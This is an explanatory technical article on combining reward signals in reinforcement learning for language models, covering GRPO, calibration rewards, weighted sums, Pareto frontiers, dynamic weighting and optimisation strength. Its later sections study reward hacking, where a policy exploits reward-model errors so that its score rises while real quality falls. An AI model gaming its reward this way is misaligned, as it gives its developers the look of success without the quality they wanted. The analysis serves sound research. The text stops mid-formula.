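# Combining several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including rewards for calibration

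## Rewards, policy updates and calibration

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts and adjusting the program to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text. The model responds to prompts, some procedure scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards those that scored well.

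In the simplest case, the score measures one quality, such as whether the answer is right, but developers now often score several. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists some examples. The developers of DeepSeek R1 and Magistral gave small rewards for following a set format and for reasoning in a single language, and those of INTELLECT-2 applied a small penalty for length. Some researchers also reward a model for accurately stating how sure it is. Each of these scores is a reward signal. An update can move the model in only one direction, so the signals must be combined at some point. A developer can multiply each signal by a fixed weight and add the results (a weighted sum), often as a main reward minus an additive penalty. A developer can also keep a signal apart from the others for at least part of the update, as a separate reward dimension.

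### The policy and its reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written π. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and it generates a response by sampling from that distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training moves probability from some responses to others. The policy learns only from responses it already sometimes produces, because a response it never produces receives no reward.

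For qualities that nobody can check by rule, such as clarity or tact, the reward usually comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network learns to give each response a score r such that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If one response scores two points higher than another, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 88%. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores. A reward-model score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, which makes it awkward to add to a correctness score that runs from 0 to 1.

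No reward model is necessary when a rule can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to sum prime numbers, and a short program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the known answer. In another, the task is to write code, and the reward is 1 if every test passes.

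A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy can exploit its errors. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split one set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped showing up on the other. Developers commonly restrain the policy with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before this stage. Training then maximises

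average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. A response that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference contributes log 2, or about 0.69, which reduces the reward by 0.069 when β = 0.1. KL divergence is also a common measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how far training has moved the policy from its starting point towards higher reward. Lambert reports that the developers of several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, dropped the KL penalty as training runs grew longer and rewards became harder to exploit.

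### One update, with numbers

Most experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to predict the reward and compares each response's actual reward with that prediction. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the rest of the group's, so it doesn't need the extra network.

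Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77, and the policy writes four responses. The first is correct. The second counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, the third leaves out 2 and gets 75, and the fourth stops before 19 and gets 58.

| Answer | Reward | Reward − group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 78 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
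| 58 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The group mean is 0.25. The squared differences from it sum to 0.75. Divide by three (one less than the number of responses) and take the square root, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The advantage is the difference from the mean divided by that standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Some papers instead divide the sum of squared deviations by four, the group size, which would make the advantages 1.73 and −0.58. The worked figures in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with dividing by one less than the group size.

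Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. The update makes each token of the first response more likely, with a strength of 1.5, and each token of the other three less likely, with a strength of 0.5. A clipping rule limits the update, so that once a token has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the policy wrote the response, making it even more likely does not improve the training objective. *DeepSeekMath* used larger groups of 64 responses to each question and included the KL penalty, with β at 0.04, directly in the training objective. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, where it would alter the advantages.

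If two of the four responses had been right, the advantages would have been 0.87 and −0.87, so a lone success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every difference from the mean would be zero and the group would provide no learning signal. For this reason, Lambert notes, many developers train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A reward of 10 in place of 1 would leave every advantage in the table unchanged, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation would grow by the same factor. When there are several reward signals, however, their relative scales matter, and so does whether the division by the standard deviation comes before or after the signals are combined.

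### Stated confidence and how to score it

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways to get a confidence figure from a language model into three groups: probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, agreement among repeated samples, and a number the model writes next to its answer. The written number is the stated confidence, c. Since it is part of the response, a reward can act on it directly.

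A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. Here the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14, and perfect calibration would give 0.

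The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (c − a)², where c is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The squares for the ten answers add up to 1.96, so the average is 0.196.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers form 25 such pairs, which score 19.5 in total, so the AUROC is 19.5/25 = 0.78. Random confidences would give 0.5 on average. Halving every confidence in the table would not change the AUROC, even if it made calibration worse.

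If all ten confidences are replaced with 0.5, they match the model's accuracy, since it is right half the time. All the answers fall into one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0. But nobody could use these confidences to decide which answers to check. The AUROC drops to 0.5 and the Brier score worsens from 0.196 to 0.25. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that the confidences are useful, and it should be reported with an AUROC or a Brier score. The fair baseline for a Brier score is p(1 − p), which a model with accuracy p gets by stating p every time.

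The Brier score suits training for another reason. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for stating c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest at c = p. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule: the best number to state is the true one. With a minus sign in front, it can serve as a reward.

### What a correctness reward leaves out

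The usual RLVR reward does not have this property. To see why, let p be the probability that the policy's best guess is correct.

Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Say "I don't know": 0.

Guess and state c = 0.1: p. Guess and state c = 0.99: p.

The first line implies that any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance, unless the developer gives credit for abstaining. The second implies that the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in training makes it more accurate.

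In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs of supporting text. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so there was often good reason for doubt. RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they then asked the trained model for its confidence, its ECE was 0.37, its Brier score 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50. A model with 63% accuracy would get the same figures by giving 100% confidence for every answer. The averages on six other datasets show the same pattern, with 53.9% accuracy, an ECE and a Brier score of 0.46 each, and an AUROC of 0.50.

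On HotpotQA, the untrained model's ECE was 0.53, so RLVR improved calibration by that measure. But ECE improved because accuracy rose towards the model's inflated confidence. On the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Ma and colleagues also note that ECE can improve in this way, so they report an additional version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of over-confidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

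The two-line argument explains why nothing corrects over-confidence, but not why confidence goes up. Ma and colleagues offer a reason that applies to the probabilities the model assigns to its own responses. A policy that puts all its probability on a single correct response earns the maximum correctness reward, so training can end there. In their proposition, they make the stronger claim that every optimal policy has this form. That seems wrong, because a policy that splits its probability between two correct responses also earns the maximum reward every time.

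### Whose uncertainty

The uncertainty discussed so far is the policy's uncertainty about whether its own answer is right. A reward model can also be unreliable, and papers use the same word for its uncertainty about whether its score matches what people would say.

Uncertainty in the policy can easily occur without uncertainty in the reward model, and vice versa. In RLVR on arithmetic, there is no reward model, so only the policy can be uncertain. When the task is to write a sonnet, there is no right answer for a stated confidence to refer to, but a reward model that learned mostly from comparisons of factual answers may misjudge the poem badly. This can't be seen from its output, because a predicted preference of 50% can mean either that people are split between two poems or that the reward model has seen nothing like them. One way to tell is to train several reward models and measure how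 much their scores differ. Lambert mentions such ensembles among the remedies for over-optimisation.

The remedies also differ. A calibration reward is higher when the policy reports its own uncertainty accurately, so a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.1 loses very little on that signal. An uncertainty penalty lowers a response's reward whenever the reward model's score looks unreliable, however confident the policy was.

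### Where the signals can meet

Between the scoring of a response and the change to the policy there are several places to join one signal to another.

1. In the reward. The developer adds the signals into one number per response before any comparison takes place. Liu and colleagues describe this as the usual practice with GRPO. Damani and colleagues do it with correctness minus the Brier score, so that a right answer at c = 0.8 earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one at 0.8 earns −0.64.

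2. In the advantage. Each signal gets its own group mean and standard deviation, and the algorithm adds the results. This is the method that Liu and colleagues propose.

3. Through a gate or a constraint. A gated reward pays only when another signal has passed a threshold: a bonus for brevity, say, that only correct answers can earn. A constraint sets a limit on one signal and lets training maximise another within it.

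4. On different tokens. Ma and colleagues have the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The correctness reward then updates only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only those of the confidence.

5. In different outputs. The policy writes its answer and then, separately, a second text such as a report on how it reached that answer. Each text has a reward of its own, so that a frank report need not cost the answer anything.

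## The weighted sum and what it can express

A weighted sum gives each response a single reward:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

An additive penalty is a term with a negative weight. The weights determine how much of one reward makes up for a loss of another. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), a mine produces several minerals, the weights are the day's prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is what the owner earns. If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.25, a gain of one point in correctness offsets a loss of four points in brevity. This ratio stays the same however brief or correct the responses already are.

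*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents that search for documents before answering, and adds a bonus with a weight of 0.25 to the main reward. The main reward is an F1 score, which measures overlap with the known answer, and the bonus measures progress in finding the right documents. Both range from 0 to 1, so an answer with an F1 of 1 always gets a higher total than one with an F1 of 0. For F1 scores closer together, the lower one can get the higher total. An F1 of 0.6 with the full bonus totals 0.85, while an F1 of 0.8 with no bonus totals 0.80.

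Even with a correctness score of 0 or 1, the guarantee that no wrong answer scores above a right one covers only single responses. Training maximises the average reward, in which gains in brevity can still offset losses in correctness at the fixed rate set by the weights. With a brevity weight of 0.25, a policy that is right 90% of the time with an average brevity of 0.5 earns 0.9 + 0.125 = 1.025. A policy that is right 80% of the time with perfect brevity earns 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, so training would favour the less accurate policy.

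### The Pareto frontier and the coin toss

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so any policy that does better than one of them on some quality does worse on another. A policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is always on the frontier. The standard objection to weighted sums is that some policies on the frontier are not the best under any weights.

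Suppose a policy can give three responses, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two qualities. None dominates another. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the third response never has the highest total. On a graph, it lies below the straight line between the other two. If it scored (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the line and have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

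This objection fails if the policy can choose at random. A policy that picks the first option half the time and the second otherwise averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4). The survey makes the same point with options worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Random mixing can reach any point on the line between two policies' average scores, so the frontier of average scores never bends inward. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the general result that weighted sums can find every Pareto optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. A language model samples its responses, so it is already a random policy, and using a weighted sum does not rule out any Pareto optimal combination of average scores.

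Some recent work overlooks this. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weights provably miss parts of the frontier, but the survey they cite limits that failure to deterministic policies. They also argue that a network's scores are far from a linear function of its parameters. That could stop training from reaching a good mixture, but the problem would lie in the network and the optimiser, and changing the reward may or may not help.

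At w = 0.5, always choosing the first option, always choosing the second and every mixture of the two earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't steer training to the even mixture. A KL penalty does, by making the best policy give each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(R/β). If the reference policy picks the three options equally often and β = 0.1, the best policy picks them 42%, 42% and 16% of the time at w = 0.5, and 63%, 23% and 14% of the time at w = 0.55. Without the penalty, the best policy would always choose the first option at any w above 0.5.

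### When every response must be good

Choosing between policies by coin toss doesn't help someone who asks only once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes cases where people benefit from a policy's average over many runs from cases where they benefit from each individual outcome. A medical patient, for example, is in the second case because they get only one course of treatment.

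Suppose a response is only as useful as the lower of its two scores. If we apply this rule to average scores, the mixture is worth min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 and the third option is worth 0.4. If we apply it to each response separately, every response from the mixture is worth min(1, 0) = 0, while the third option is still worth 0.4, so the objection to the weighted sum holds in this second case.

In an example from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning*, a language model is asked how many times the Lakers, a basketball team, have won the finals. One answer gives only the number and scores 1.0 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Another adds some history, part of it wrong, and scores 0.3 for factuality and 1.0 for completeness. With equal weights of 1, both total 1.3, so an answer scoring 0.6 on each would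 lose with 1.2. A reader might well prefer that third answer to a random choice between a terse answer and an inaccurate one.

The developer can fix this by taking the minimum, or some other function of the scores, for each response before averaging. The result is still a single number, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it when the reward comes once, at the end of a response. Tasks with rewards along the way are harder because the minimum of two running totals doesn't split into separate rewards for each step. The survey shows that the best next action can then depend on the rewards the policy has already collected.

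### Is one number enough?

What a weighted sum can express bears on a wider dispute about whether a single number can represent everything an agent should pursue. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They define reward as a single number, which they say "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

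Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum misses trade-offs where the frontier bends inward. They are right, but random policies can do at least as well as those trade-offs when only average rewards matter. For single responses, a non-linear function of the rewards can select those trade-offs and still give a single number. Their objection therefore applies more to fixed weights than to scalar reward.

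They also point out that no single number can represent some preferences. Under a lexicographic preference, any gain on the first quality, however tiny, outweighs any gain on the second. If both qualities vary continuously, no scoring function reproduces that order. If correctness is 0 or 1 and the bonus is small, a weighted sum reproduces the order for single responses, but not for the averages that training maximises, as the accuracy and brevity figures above show.

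Vamplew and colleagues' best argument is that developers may change their minds about how much each reward matters. An agent that receives only a total of 0.9 can't determine how much came from correctness and how much from brevity. If the developer later doubles the weight on brevity, that agent has to learn again, whereas one that kept the scores separate can re-weight what it already knows. They also argue that relying on one number raises the risk of unsafe behaviour in very capable systems. That claim is harder to assess, since a developer can also leave something important out of a list of several rewards.

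Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent all goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify what a goal must satisfy for the older hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright.

### A sum that works like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the addition but change what goes into it. For each prompt they choose a benchmark response, and they count a response as good on some quality if people would prefer it to the benchmark. By the reward model's own formula, the probability of that is σ(r − b), where b is the benchmark's score. They replace each score with the logarithm of this probability:

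u = log σ(r₁ − b₁) + log σ(r₂ − b₂).

Adding the logarithms of the two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgements on the two qualities are independent for a given response, this product is the probability that the response is good on both. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by this product and rescales, so it behaves like the original policy restricted to responses that are good on both.

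With both benchmarks at 0, two responses with the same plain sum come out far apart:

| Scores | Plain sum | Chance good on first | Chance good on second | Chance good on both | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 2 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 11.7% | −2.145 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 53.4% | −0.627 |

At β = 1, the plain sum would leave the relative odds of the two responses unchanged, while the transformed sum would multiply the odds of the balanced response by about 4.6. The transform also flattens at high scores. Raising a response's chance of beating the benchmark from 99% to 99.9% makes the response ten times as likely under raw scores, but only about 1% more likely after the transform.

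This soft "and" doesn't always favour balance. If the earlier options are treated as reward-model scores, (1, 0) has a 36.6% chance of being good on both counts and (0.4, 0.4) has a 35.8% chance, so the lopsided option still ranks higher. Lowering both benchmarks to −2 reverses the order.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, and compared the transform with the best of nine weightings of the plain sum. They used a larger reward model to count how often a response beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better at every KL divergence they tried, and its lead was largest where training had moved the policy furthest. It also did better when they picked the best of several samples without training the policy, which suggests that the advantage isn't only protection against reward hacking. But the larger reward model was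 trained on the same preference data as the reward models used to train the policy, so it may make the same errors.

The developer still has to set priorities, now by choosing the benchmarks. A low benchmark for helpfulness is easy to beat, so training soon shifts to improving harmlessness. In the training runs, the best plain sum gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, so Wang and colleagues set its benchmark higher, at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses. The benchmark also has to suit the prompt. In a test on helpfulness alone, using zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward.

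### Choosing the weights

Most developers choose weights by hand. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists Kimi k1.5, whose developers combined verifiable rewards, a reward model and a length reward with an explicit weight. Trying out a weight usually takes a training run, but some checks can be done without one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* applied several candidate weights to 3,840 saved attempts before any training with the combined reward, and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts or the sign of an advantage. This shows how a weight affects the policy's current responses, but not whether the policy will later neglect the main task for an easier bonus.

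Dynamic weighting changes the weights during training, usually because some signals are easier to learn than others. *SAW* (2026) reports that in equal-weight training on ToolRL, a tool-use task, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) likewise re-weights the advantages to shift the update towards objectives the policy has yet to master. GRPO does part of this even without dynamic weighting, because if every response in a group gets the same format score, subtracting the group mean removes that score, whatever its weight.

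Li and colleagues use the simplest dynamic rule. After each batch, they multiply every weight by exp(−λ × score) and rescale the weights to add up to 1, so the lowest-scoring signal gains weight. With equal starting weights, scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and λ = 1, the weights become 0.35 and 0.65. If the scores don't change, the next update gives 0.23 and 0.77. GPT-4 compared responses to 50 dialogue prompts and chose this method's 66% of the time, against 10% for fixed weights and 22% for a constraint-based method.

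But the rule depends heavily on the scale of each signal. In those experiments, BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text, stayed below 0.005, while another signal stayed above 0.4. With raw scores, the rule would keep adding weight to BLEU however well the policy did. Li and colleagues offer a smoothing function and a bias term to correct for this, but these bring back some of the hand-tuning.

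de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, set weights from the gradients of the classifiers that score each style. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write text that was both negative and informal, and 60.3% of its outputs managed both. Fixed weights on the classifiers' probabilities managed 38.5%. But fixed weights reached 56.8% once they rounded each probability to a plain yes or no, so most of the gain was available without dynamic weights.

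Lu and colleagues tested two newer methods on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The first tracks hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the best checkpoints so far dominate. When a new checkpoint enlarges that region, the method multiplies the next batch's rewards by a larger factor, between 0.5 and 2. The factor is the same for all three rewards, so their relative weights never change, despite the name "weight adaptation". With standard GRPO the factor has no effect at all, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

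Lu and colleagues still report different GRPO results with the first method. With weights that favour accuracy, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and responses shortened from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. Unless their version of GRPO leaves out the division, these differences are probably noise between runs, which casts doubt on similar gains elsewhere in the comparison. The second method, unlike the first, changes the objectives' relative weights, using gradients to estimate how much each objective contributes to overall improvement. Lu and colleagues report that on Qwen3-8B it gave better trade-offs than three fixed weightings.

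Another approach calculates the weights from the ratings themselves, before any training of the policy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a large language model rate responses against ten safety rules. They found that rules whose ratings were widely spread agreed less often with human preferences. On one dataset, the correlation between a rule's entropy (a measure of that spread) and its accuracy was −0.96. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

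wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ),

where H is the entropy and τ is 2 by default. A rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61. One that gives the same rating 90% of the time and a second rating otherwise has an entropy of 0.33. If these were the only two rules, their weights would be about 0.35 and 0.65.

RewardBench tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. On its safety part, ENCORE scored 88.5% and equal weights scored 85.5%. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, the overall score rose more, from 77.7% to 83.1%.

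Low entropy is a doubtful sign of a rule's quality, however. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, even though its ratings don't distinguish good responses from bad ones. The correlation may hold for ten carefully chosen rules but not for a set chosen carelessly. The experiments also measured only the reward model's accuracy, and we can't infer from that how a policy trained against the model would behave.

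### Postponing the choice

All these methods produce one policy with one set of priorities. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that serving many preferences this way requires a separate training run and model copy for each.

Rewarded soups need only one run per quality. The developer trains one policy for helpfulness, say, and another for harmlessness, both from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters:

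θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂.

The weights can change at any time without more training. Averaging two policies' parameters produces a new policy, whose scores could be better or worse than the average of the original policies' scores. The coin toss described earlier, which chooses between the two policies at random, is certain to give that average.

Results are mixed. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that soups handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness poorly, and that its own method reached a better frontier than either soups or fixed-weight training. It evaluated the policies with the same reward models used to train them, so the comparison can't show whether its method produced better responses or just exploited the reward models more effectively. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had more success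 with a related idea. It used DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Mixing helpfulness and verbosity after training gave a broader and smoother range of trade-offs, while each DPO run on mixed data gave only one.

The alternative is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input. In a baseline from *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), the prompt lists the objectives and their weights, with an instruction to maximise the weighted score. In a maze task, the objectives are reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. Each training example has its own randomly drawn weights, so the policy can learn what the weights mean. The reward is still a weighted sum, so a user who wants every answer to be both factual and complete can't get that just by changing the weights.

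A policy can also get a good average reward while ignoring the weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) includes a baseline policy that is trained on the same range of weights but isn't given them as input, and it learns a compromise that does well on average. Average reward therefore can't show whether users can control the policy by changing the weights. A better test is to keep the prompt the same, raise one weight and check whether the score on that quality goes up.

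## How stronger optimisation changes the effect of a combined reward

The weights in a summed reward set how much of one signal makes up for a loss of another, but not how far training moves the policy to raise the total. Two runs with the same weights can end with different balances between the signals if one run moves the policy further. The value of a signal can even fall when its weight is positive.

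### The best policy under a KL penalty

When training includes a KL penalty, the best possible policy has the exponential form already used in the coin-toss example, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give as a well-known result:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R/β) / Z.

Here R is the weighted sum and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, use the formula to rewrite the training objective. For any policy π,

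average R − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals π*.

Since R is a sum, exp(R/β) is a product of one factor per signal, exp(wₖrₖ/β). The weights and β therefore matter only through the ratios wₖ/β, and lowering β has the same effect as increasing all the weights by the same factor. For example, weights of 1 and 0.25 with β = 0.5 have the same effect as weights of 2 and 0.5 with β = 1. If one response's total reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 when β = 0.5, and by e⁴ ≈ 55 when β = 0.25. In GRPO, as noted earlier, doubling every weight changes nothing, but β and the length of training still matter. Without a KL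 penalty, the number of training steps roughly plays the role of 1/β.

### Which signals rise and which fall

One might expect stronger optimisation to improve every rewarded signal, only faster. Whether it does depends on how the signals vary together. As 1/β increases, the log probability of each response changes at a rate equal to its total R minus the policy's current average of R. Responses above the average become more common and responses below it become rarer, so

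rate of change of the average of rₖ = Cov(rₖ, R).

The covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their own averages, and it is positive when the two tend to be high together. For two signals, the rule gives

rate for signal 1 = w₁ Var(r₁) + w₂ Cov(r₁, r₂)

rate for signal 2 = w₂ Var(r₂) + w₁ Cov(r₁, r₂).

Suppose the first signal is correctness, with a variance of 0.25, and the second is brevity, with a variance of 0.04. Longer answers are more often right, so the covariance is negative, here −0.06. With both weights at 1, as optimisation strengthens, correctness rises at a rate of 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19 and brevity falls at a rate of 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, although the developer rewards both. The total reward still rises, at a rate of 0.17. In general, this rate equals the total's variance, so a rising total doesn't mean that each signal is improving.

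A larger weight on brevity fixes the problem in this case. Brevity stops falling once its weight reaches 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, and correctness starts to fall once that weight passes 0.25/0.06, or about 4.2. Any weight in between improves both, at least at first. Such a range always exists for two signals that aren't perfectly correlated, but a developer who sets the weights by how much each quality matters may well choose weights outside it.

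These rates hold only at the start. Imagine that the reference policy gives four responses equally often: two right answers with brevity 0.22 and 0.54, and two wrong ones with brevity 0.46 and 0.78. They have exactly the variances and covariance above. With both weights at 1, the best policy changes like this:

| 1/β | Right answers | Average brevity | Rate of change of brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
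| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | −0.020 |
| 1 | 68.1% | 0.482 | −0.015 |
| 2 | 82.1% | 0.473 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 97.8% | 0.491 | +0.010 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.528 | +0.004 |

As optimisation gets stronger, brevity falls, then recovers, and ends above where it began. While many answers are still wrong, the policy gains most by moving to correct ones, which tend to be long. Once nearly every answer is correct, correctness hardly varies, and the policy gains mainly by moving from the long correct answer to the short one. A developer who stopped at 1/β = 2 would conclude that the brevity reward had backfired, although brevity is above its starting level by 1/β = 10.

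The Price equation, a closely related formula from evolutionary biology, uses a covariance to express how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that the equation can't be applied repeatedly to predict later generations, because it tracks only averages and the next step depends on the whole distribution. A developer can use covariances measured on saved responses to see which reward signals will fall first, but for the same reason needs to measure them again as the policy changes.

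The formula describes the best policy at each β, but ordinary training may not follow it. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first two earn a reward of 1 while the third earns 0. Under the formula, the first response stays three times as likely as the second at every β. A plain gradient step instead changes each response's logit (its unnormalised log probability) in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the first response and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the second, so the first becomes more than three times as likely as the second, even though both earn the same reward. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a blog post from the research group Geodesic, discusses such "rich-get-richer dynamics". If two styles of answer do equally well on every signal, training can therefore still drive out the rarer one.

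### When the score and the quality part ways

The covariance rule applies to any property of a response, including ones that nobody scores. It matters most for the quality the developer wants, which the reward measures only approximately. Optimisation improves this quality as long as its covariance with the reward is positive, and over-optimisation begins when the covariance turns negative.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are poor, with a quality of 0 and a score of 0. Another 49.9% are good, with a quality of 1 and a score of 1. The remaining 0.1% exploit an error in the reward and have a quality of 0 but a score of 2.

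| 1/β | Average score | Average quality | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
| 8 | 1.86 | 0.14 | 85.7% |

Early in optimisation, most of the variation in score is between poor and good responses, so score and quality rise together. Once few poor responses are left, most of the variation is between good responses and responses that exploit the reward. Quality then falls while the score keeps rising, so the score alone does not show when the decline began.

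An additive penalty can delay this without preventing it. In the table, exploits become as common as good answers when 1/β reaches about 6.2. If a second signal detects the exploits and deducts 0.5, they still score 1.5, which is more than good answers score, and they become as common at about 12.4. Only a deduction of more than 1 makes exploits rarer relative to good answers as 1/β grows. A penalty that looks sufficient in a short run may therefore fail in a longer one, even if the reward weights stay the same.

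Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

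d(a − b d) for picking the best of several samples,

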